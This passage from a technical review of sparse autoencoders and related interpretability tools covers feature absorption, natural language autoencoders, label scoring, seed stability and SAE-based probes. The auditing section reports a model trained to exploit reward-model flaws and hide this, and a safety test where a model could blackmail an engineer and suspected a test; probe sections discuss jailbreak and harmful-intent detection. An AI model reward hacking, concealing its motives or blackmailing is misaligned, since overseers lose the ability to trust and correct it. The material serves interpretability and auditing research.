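A user could correct the counts by estimating recall separately for each model. In the last row, dividing 24% by 0.80 and 21% by 0.467 gives the true frequencies of 30% and 45%. But a recall of 80% estimated from 50 known apologies has a margin of error of about 11 points. To find 50 apologies from A, a judge would have to read about 170 of its answers, chosen at random, and the judge's count would already directly estimate how often A apologises.

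### Better training and groups of latents

Matryoshka SAEs, such as those in Gemma Scope 2, discourage absorption because their early latents must also produce a reconstruction on their own. If "starts with S" is an early latent and "short" a late one, leaving "starts with S" inactive on the word "short" worsens that reconstruction. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that Matryoshka SAEs were strongest at a moderate L0 in SAEBench, a collection of SAE tests. However, optimising several reconstructions at once leaves an SAE less freedom to optimise the full one. Tian and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs became less sensitive as they got wider, as did the other six types they tested.

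Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to reduce the remaining absorption by replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text with "...". The idea is to break up combinations of words that often occur together, so that the SAE relies less on them. These are the results for Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B, where a higher absorption score means less absorption:

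| L0 | Absorption score: normal | With masking | Variance explained: normal | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| 40 | 97.4 | 98.8 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| 80 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| 160 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 69.9% | 71.1% |

Masking helped most in the sparsest SAE and made absorption slightly worse at an L0 of 80 or 160. Raising L0 from 20 to 40 improved the absorption score more than masking did, but Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in SAEs with a high L0 tend to have high recall and low precision. More masking also makes the SAE's reconstructions less accurate. On the small model Pythia-160M, masking half of the tokens improved the absorption score from 86.1 to 89.6 but lowered the variance explained from 72.2% to 69.5%.

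*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to the usual penalty, which treats each activation separately and so doesn't encourage an SAE to use the same latent for the same feature every time. It adds a loss term that encourages consistent use of latents across a batch, and reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. Like masking, this method changes how an SAE is trained, so it cannot fix a downloaded one.

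With a downloaded SAE, the practical remedy is to group several latents and count a property as present if any of them is active. This works well for splitting, but false alarms add up. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a refusal. One latent is active on 30 of those 50 and on 19 other answers, so its precision is 61%. Two more latents together add 12 refusals, but each also adds 19 false alarms. Using all three raises recall from 60% to 84% but lowers precision to 42% (42 ÷ 99).

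Absorption is harder to fix this way. Every common word starting with S could have its own absorbing latent, and a search for labels about first letters would not find one labelled "short". Cosine similarity with the probe is only a weak clue, since it is 0.12 for latent 1085. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ, because an absorbing latent adds the general feature to the reconstruction, but its activation doesn't depend on that feature. However, other problems may cause the same mismatch.

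### Written descriptions instead of a dictionary

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), released in May 2026, describe activations in text instead of using a fixed dictionary. One copy of the language model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to better reconstructions. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

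A description can combine ideas in ways that no single latent does. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. They suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

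Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with SAEs in an auditing test. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. An AI agent had to work out the reason for the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the motive behind them.

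The SAE and the NLA learned from the same kind of general text, but the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the flaws that the SAE had never encountered. This is useful to an auditor, but the comparison therefore does not show how much of the NLA's advantage comes from using sentences instead of latents. The NLA also had to be trained on the right layer. Versions trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of the odd habits but not the reward model.

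The descriptions can be wrong in ways that a list of latents cannot. For a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. Training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims. Claims about the text are easy to check, unlike claims about what the model was thinking.

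An NLA can also leave out something important. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer and sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The NLA's descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens from each answer mentioned this suspicion less often than the answers did. Even its descriptions of tokens right next to the statement did not mention it.

People can try the NLAs for open models on Neuronpedia. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took 16 GPUs a day and a half, after the initial training on summaries. Running one also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. The answers in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of ten chatbots came to about 2.4 million tokens, so describing one activation per token would require about 1.2 billion tokens of output. The descriptions would also be hard to count, because the same idea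 can appear in different words. For a collection of that size, it makes more sense to run an SAE on everything and use an NLA on a few hundred tokens where the answers look strange or the reconstruction error is large.

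## Do the features and their labels mean what they seem to?

An active latent can also mislead a reader. Its label is a guess, and the usual tests of labels are easy to pass. Even an accurately labeled latent may exist only because of the random weights the SAE started from, and a second SAE trained on the same model could give a different list of features.

### How labels get their scores

Researchers commonly test a label in three ways. In detection, an LLM judge reads the label and decides which of a set of new texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the latent. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

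Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical detection test. GPT-4o-mini wrote each label from up to 15 texts on which the latent was most active. It then sorted 50 texts that activated the latent at various strengths and 50 random texts that did not. The score is the share of texts it sorted correctly.

Random inactive texts make this test easy. Suppose a latent responds only to apologies for late deliveries and is active in 1% of texts, but is labeled "apologies", and 5% of the inactive texts contain other apologies. On 50 active and 50 inactive texts, a judge who applied the label perfectly would be right 97.5% of the time on average. But among 10,000 texts, the latent would be active in 100, and another 495 would contain an apology, so it would be active in only 17% of the texts that fit its label.

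A simulation or detection test that uses only the strongest activations is even easier to pass, because the label only has to fit texts like the ones it came from. Weak activations matter in practice, since Jiang and colleagues count a feature as active at any value above zero.

One remedy is to use hard negatives, which are inactive texts that resemble the active ones. If all 50 inactive texts in the example contained apologies, the judge would wrongly accept every one, and the score would fall to 50%. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) describes earlier work by Ma and colleagues that selects inactive texts by similarity of meaning for this reason.

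### One label for many latents

McCann himself studied a different problem, in which several latents share a label. He examined 722 latents of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared theirs with at least one other latent. The label "plural nouns" belonged to 101 latents in 18 places in the two models. According to the researchers' notes, some of these were active in algebra, some in scientific texts and code, and some in several languages.

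Picking out one of 722 latents takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, which leaves a shortfall of 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about seven latents (2^2.85).

These numbers may not hold for a whole dictionary. The most common labels concern singular and plural words, so the researchers evidently concentrated on a few grammatical topics, where repeats are likely. Some repeats also come from different layers, so a user who reads texts with a single SAE would never see them together. But ten of the latents labelled "she" came from the same place in one model.

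A detection test cannot reveal this problem. If two latents have the same label and are active on the same test texts, they get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. McCann proposes a discrimination score, which compares each latent with others that are often active on the same texts. The judge sees two texts, one that activates only the first latent and one that activates only one of the others, and decides which better fits the first latent's label. A label that fits both equally well scores about 0.5. With eight similar latents and four pairs of texts for each, this takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score. McCann has not yet tried it on real labels.

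Shared labels do little harm in a search for texts with plural nouns, because latents with the same label can be grouped. They are a bigger problem in dataset diffing. If chatbot A activates a "plural nouns" latent more often than chatbot B, the real difference could be that A writes more about algebra. Jiang and colleagues reduce this risk by writing new labels from the texts they are comparing.

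### Training models to write better labels

Two methods from 2026 train a language model to write labels. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with the chat version of the host model, adds a latent's direction to its activations, and trains it to produce the latent's Neuronpedia label. The trained model then writes several candidate labels for other latents, and a second language model writes texts to fit each candidate. These texts are run through the host model and its SAE to measure how strongly they activate the latent. Further training makes the most successful candidate more likely and a plausible but less successful one less likely. The paper reports two rounds of this process.

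The table compares the results with Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, and with labels written by two stronger models. It shows generative accuracy, in percent, which measures how reliably a language model can use a label to write texts that activate the latent. The tests covered two layers of each host model.

| Host model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
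|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second layer | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first layer | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second layer | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first layer | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, second layer | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

For Gemma 2 9B and Llama, Claude's labels alone achieved at least three quarters of the improvement over the default labels. Someone with old labels could therefore get most of the benefit by relabelling with a stronger model. SAEExplainer was also best on most of the other measures, though GPT-5 and Claude were slightly better on a few.

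The default label for one Gemma latent was about coding syntax and web development, but a text written from that label did not activate the latent. SAEExplainer's label was about the core library of the programming language Dart, and a text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, above the previous maximum of 80.6. But SAEExplainer's training rewards a candidate label only for the highest activation among the texts written from it. This favours labels that describe a latent's strongest activations and could leave the weaker ones unexplained.

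The other method, from Meng, Guo and colleagues' *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), also labels a latent from its direction, without looking for example texts. They trained chat versions of Gemma 3 on up to 48,000 quality-filtered Neuronpedia labels, then had the models label new latents. The new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% of latents at layer 16 of the 27B model, but for at most 26.7% at layer 53 of the same model and 5.5% at layer 22 of the 1B model.

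Agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't make a label correct, because Neuronpedia's labels are guesses too. The method is fast, so it could provide first guesses for SAEs with millions of unlabelled latents, but at the deeper layers most of those guesses would need checking.

### Partly random SAEs

Better labels can't help if the features themselves are arbitrary. To test whether SAEs recover real features, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They trained SAEs with a matching 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the features, and the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

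Real language models have no list of true features to compare with. For these, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which one part stayed random:

- The frozen decoder kept its random starting directions, while the encoder learned normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder could change each direction, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder kept its random weights, which largely determined what each latent responded to, while the thresholds and the decoder learned.

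These results are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Single-latent accuracy measures how well the best latent detects a property such as a text's language or sentiment, and guessing would score 50%. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about something without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Single-latent accuracy | Editing score |
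|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.641 |

Labels for the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 in the detection test, almost as high as the fully trained SAE's 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The frozen decoder came closest on single-latent accuracy, and the soft-frozen decoder came closest on editing. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on single-latent accuracy and 20 of 30 on editing.

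The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is the direction of a real feature at right angles to it, training can move the latent to

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 f

Its cosine similarity to r is still 0.8, but its similarity to f is now 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 (1 ÷ √2304). The encoder is unrestricted, so training can make the latent active exactly when the feature is present. A good label for it may well describe something real.

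The experiments therefore show that high scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's own features. The experiments do not show that trained SAEs have learned nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluation methods, not SAEs in general.

### SAEs for models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained TopK SAEs on the activations and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents from each SAE.

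The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so "cat" had a different vector at each occurrence. Labels for this control scored close to chance.

A random network still gives the same token similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for "cat" even though the network's weights encode nothing about cats. The label "the word 'cat'" is then correct and scores well.

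Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many different tokens activate a latent. If π(v) is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token v, the entropy is

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

Entropy is 0 for a latent active on one token and log 8 = 2.08 for one spread evenly over eight. It increased in the deeper layers of the trained models, where latents responded to more varied tokens, but stayed low in the random models. Trained models have more abstract features, which the label scores don't reflect.

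A latent for a single word is still accurate, but someone reading chatbot answers could get the same result from a keyword search. A high score means more for a label like "reluctant agreement", which can apply to many different words.

### Agreement between seeds

A stricter test of a feature is whether it appears again when someone trains the SAE from a different random seed, which sets its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of features were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds on the output of an MLP in Llama 3 8B. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a pair as shared only if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions.

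On Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of their latents. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched latents could still have good labels. For example, one latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a detection score of 0.865 but no close match in the other SAE of the pair. The shared fraction was lower for wider SAEs and higher after longer training.

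Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had one with a similar decoder direction. They called a latent stable if at least 95% did, and unstable if at most 5% did. They then repeated the test with other types of SAE, all with 16,384 latents:

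| Type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

These shares are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the SAEs are narrower and only the decoder directions have to match. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents were unstable. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply but the labels could still score well, so measuring stability detects a problem that label scores miss.

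Unstable latents matter less for reconstruction. Removing stable latents did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly made up for the unstable ones being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable latents but only 11.3% for stable ones, and GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the labels alone with 88% accuracy. A user with only one SAE can therefore be more cautious about labels that describe word fragments.

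Although the individual directions of unstable latents change from one SAE to another, together they occupy a similar part of the activation space in every SAE, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Each SAE recovered the plane but divided it up differently, so a latent in it had about a 25% chance of reappearing in another SAE.

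Each study trained its SAEs on the same text in the same order, so SAEs from different makers could agree even less. This is hard to test with the published SAEs. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed, so similarities between them may partly come from the shared seed.

### Width and the meaning of "the same feature"

An SAE's features also depend on its width. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if the set is unique and complete and each feature is indivisible. They tested completeness and indivisibility on GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents.

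One test of completeness added latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one. If a new latent reduced the reconstruction error, the narrower SAE had missed something. If it increased the error, the narrower SAE already covered that information and the new latent duplicated it. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE half its size, including one that was active on "make sure".

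Wider SAEs are more complete, but their latents often represent combinations of features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so it uses two latents for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it uses only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent SAE, although it has no latent for "blue" in general.

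To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E. On average, it used four parts per latent and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time when given only the labels of the parts. Although much of each direction remains unexplained, the result makes it unlikely that ever wider SAEs will converge on one set of basic features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing one that suits the task.

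All these comparisons also depend on what counts as the same feature. In November 2026, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguished three kinds of similarity between latents: in their decoder directions, in when they are active, and in their effects on the model's output. If h_j and h_k are the activation values of two latents, the second kind is

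ρ = E[h_j h_k] ÷ √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²])

where E is the average over texts. The first two kinds can disagree completely, even in SAEs with perfect reconstruction. Suppose one latent is active on lowercase "l" and another on capital "L", and both add the same direction. Their decoder similarity is 1, but ρ is 0 because they are never active together. Two latents with directions at right angles can also be active on exactly the same tokens with proportional values, which gives a decoder similarity of 0 and a ρ of 1.

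If the changes are small and the later layers respond the same way to every text, the third kind equals ρ times the cosine similarity of the two latents' effects on the output. Latents that are rarely active together therefore count as different by this measure, even if they push the output in the same direction.

Matching latents one to one also hides splits. Suvorikova and colleagues instead let a latent match several partners, dividing its share of the total activation among them. If a latent splits into two that carry 70% and 30% of its squared activation, their ρ with the original is √0.7 = 0.84 and √0.3 = 0.55, so a cutoff of 0.7 would miss the smaller part. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% refers to directions, but when people use SAEs to count properties of texts, agreement about when latents are active matters most.

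### The case for a model's own neurons

A model's own neurons don't depend on the seed or width chosen when training an SAE, and using them involves no reconstruction error. Researchers turned to SAEs mainly because neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in an essay for Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that this was largely a mistake.

Cammarata worked on some of the early examples of mixed neurons and now thinks that he and others misread them. He thinks a neuron usually starts with one job and then takes on related ones. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who sees only the final neuron may take this for an arbitrary mixture. A pole is one end of a neuron's range, either strongly positive or strongly negative. From audits he calls preliminary, Cammarata estimates that about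 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

In November, Tigges and colleagues followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge given a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. Replacing a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

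In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, and used the neurons to trace how a model reaches its answers.

The evidence still has gaps. The 95% accuracy comes from comparisons with random text, which make the detection test easy, so it needs repeating with hard negatives. The descriptions also work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions. Average loss can change little even when rare behaviour is damaged, so the 2.9% does not prove that the weak activations are unimportant.

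*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also objects to the choice of texts, arguing that an explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations. It asks for tests on gibberish, tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt.

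Readable neurons would not settle the question of superposition. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) treats that question as separate from whether individual neurons respond to several unrelated features. Readable neurons also would not replace most downloadable SAEs, which decompose the residual stream. The stream has no neurons of its own, so a list of readable neurons shows what one component of a layer adds to the stream but does not divide the stream's total into features.

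### Labels for texts and units of computation

A user can count apologies in chatbot answers with any latent that is active when there is an apology. Saying that the model uses an "apology" feature also requires evidence that later parts of the model respond to it. A latent can be active on apologies without having the effect its label suggests, because the label describes when the latent is active, while its effect depends on its direction and on how the rest of the model uses it.

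Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights to look for each latent's direct effect on the output. They multiplied the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about a quarter of latents clearly favoured a group of related tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer", though this share depends on the cutoffs they chose. The other latents may affect the output less directly, for example by changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to.

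They then set some of these latents to zero in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The score of the favoured token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the layer. Setting an equally strong latent without a clear group of tokens to zero changed it by only 0.02 to 0.13 points. This is good evidence that latents with a clear group of tokens affect what the model writes next.

A change in the output when a latent is set to zero doesn't prove that the model uses the feature as one unit. In a hypothetical model, the direction f represents formal language, s represents instructions to the reader, and later layers use the two separately. Legal notices often contain both, so the SAE learns a single latent with the direction (f + s) ÷ √2, which is labelled "legal notices". The label is accurate, and setting the latent to zero changes the output because it removes part of both f and s, but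 the model never uses "legal notices" as a single feature. To detect this, a researcher would have to remove f and s separately and check whether the two effects add up to the effect of removing both.

Jiang and colleagues' comparison of chatbots does not depend on this distinction, because the judge checked their hypotheses against the chatbots' answers. But the distinction matters for OpenAI's explanation of why GPT-4o became malicious, so it was important that the researchers also added and removed the villain latent's direction.

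## Do the features beat simple baselines at detecting and steering?

An SAE feature can be useful even if the host model never uses it as a unit, as long as it does some job better than a simpler tool. The usual alternative for detecting a known property is a linear probe, which requires the host model and some labelled examples but no SAE. To change what a model writes, a user can add the difference between two average activations or write a better prompt. In most direct comparisons, the simpler method did at least as well as the SAE features. But several of these comparisons gave one side more information than the other, so the scores have to be read alongside the baselines used.

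### Probes for 113 properties

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, which ranged from simple ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. The probes received Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text, mostly from layer 20.

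The main baseline was logistic regression, which multiplies each of the activation's 3,584 numbers by a weight and adds up the products. Four other methods, including a small neural network, also used the raw activations. For the SAE probes, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the same activations through Gemma Scope SAEs. They picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" texts, then fitted a logistic regression to those latents alone.

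The score was AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

With many SAEs to choose from, one will often beat the baseline by luck. To avoid counting such wins, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on separate validation data and then measured its AUC on test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data, and an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.86. Adding the SAE probe then lowers the final score from 0.88 to 0.86, because the probe is chosen for its higher validation AUC.

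With up to 1,024 training examples per task, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they also tried as few as two training examples, class splits as uneven as 5% to 95%, and training data with up to half the labels flipped. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score under any of these conditions.

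They also did worse than logistic regression overall on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Its label mentioned living rooms but did not indicate that it worked only in English.

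### Why labelled examples favour the raw activation

A linear probe can use any direction in activation space, and the labelled examples determine which one, whereas the SAE's directions were fixed before anyone chose the task. The SAE also discards part of the activation, which a classifier trained on its latents cannot recover.

The toy recipe from the beginning shows how this can happen. Its activation was (1.6, 1.3, 3.0), and the SAE kept "cooking" at 3.0 and "instructions" at 2.0 but missed a faint safety warning. A second recipe, without the warning, has the activation (1.2, 1.6, 3.0), and the SAE again gives 3.0 for "cooking" and 2.0 for "instructions". Because the latents are the same, no classifier using only the latents can tell the two recipes apart. A linear probe on the activations with the weights (0.8, −0.6, 0) gives 0.5 for the recipe with the warning and 0 for the other.

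SAE probes might help because a classifier with few inputs has less room to learn accidental patterns. A probe on 16 latents fits 16 weights instead of 3,584. But when there are few examples, selecting those 16 from a large dictionary can also pick up accidental patterns. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, each active in a random fifth of all texts. With five positive and five negative examples, the chance that a given latent is active in exactly the positive ones is 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁵, or about 1 in 9,500. We should therefore expect one or two latents to separate the examples perfectly by luck.

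### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAE probes detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained the probes on harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another, then tested them on different collections. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, and the final test used two jailbreaks absent from the training data. The researchers also made requests that only looked harmful, for example by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous question instead of answering it.

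The linear probe on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the new collections. No single SAE latent could fit the training data well, but about 20 together could. They did nearly as well as the linear probe on texts similar to the training data, but clearly worse on the new collections. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

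Smith and colleagues had expected the probes on a few latents to do better on new texts. To find out whether the SAE had lost relevant information, they trained a linear probe on its reconstruction. This probe scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the raw activation when the texts were similar to the training texts, and 0.048 lower when they were new. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for new texts, and testing only on similar ones would have missed nearly all of the loss.

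They give several other possible reasons for the gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned those concepts badly. The SAE may also represent misleading clues just as well as real ones, in which case making the probe sparse would not favor the real ones.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. Before the final tests, the researchers looked at the latents that best separated the two training collections and found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format, which probably improved the linear probe too, since it could no longer learn them.

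These results, and similar ones from other groups, led the DeepMind team to give basic SAE research a lower priority. Discussing the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that sparse probing doesn't test whether an SAE has found a model's concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because using few concepts doesn't necessarily make a classifier generalise better. A member of the team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts.

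Another commenter pointed out that a model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data. An SAE that captured the model's concept would then do worse on the human labels but might better predict when the model refuses. The DeepMind labels could not test this, because they did not depend on whether the model refused the request.

Marks considers it fairer to let a person choose or reject latents by their meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar on three of the tasks where the texts changed, using OpenAI's o1 to rank eight latents by how relevant their labels were. On two of these tasks, using only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the change of texts. Choosing by label also would not fix the latent for living rooms,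 which has a sensible label but responds only to English.

### Recognising unanswerable questions

Probes on raw activations do not always generalise well either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. The study trained on about 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of text passages with questions, and used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131K latents for a Gemma 2 chat model. At layer 31, the best single latents were right on about 80% of new SQuAD examples, and linear probes were right on about 90%.

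They then tested the latents and the linear probes on four other kinds of question. In one, a short article mentioned either a celebrity or an unknown person, and the question was how old that person was. In another, an equation either had only known variables or included one with no value. Both did well on the equations. On other questions, at least one top latent matched the linear probe, and the probe did badly on the celebrity questions.

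At layer 20, the SAE had good latents for the equations, the celebrities and a set of yes-or-no questions, but they were not the ones that had worked best on SQuAD. Adding more of the SQuAD latents improved the results on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single latent. The search missed the suitable latents because the training examples covered only one kind of unanswerable question. A user would need examples of the other kinds to find the right latents, and could then train a linear probe on the same examples.

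### One token or the whole text

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more positive conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used Gemma Scope SAEs to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language. For each latent, they added up its values over all the tokens of a text and recorded a 1 if the sum was above 1, and a 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on all these ones and zeros reached an average F1 above 0.8 and often beat both a classifier based on word counts and a linear probe on raw activations.

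However, the linear probe used only the last token's activation, while the SAE classifier used information from the whole text. If a comment opens with an insult and ends politely, the last token's activation may contain little information about the insult.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of tasks when both used the last token. On a random selection of 60 tasks, the share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. The share fell to 8.7% when the raw baseline could also use the whole text.

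The baseline needs a suitable way to combine tokens. Taking the maximum over tokens makes sense for latents, because each one stands for a separate feature and is never negative. The individual numbers in a raw activation don't each stand for a feature, and they can be negative. Suppose a property lies along the direction (1, 1), and a text has two tokens with activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3). Neither token has the property, since each scores 3 − 3 = 0. But taking the maximum of each number separately gives (3, 3), so the text wrongly scores 6.

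Kantamneni and colleagues used an attention probe instead, which learns two directions, q and v:

score = Σ w_t (v · x_t), where w_t = exp(q · x_t) ÷ Σ exp(q · x_s)

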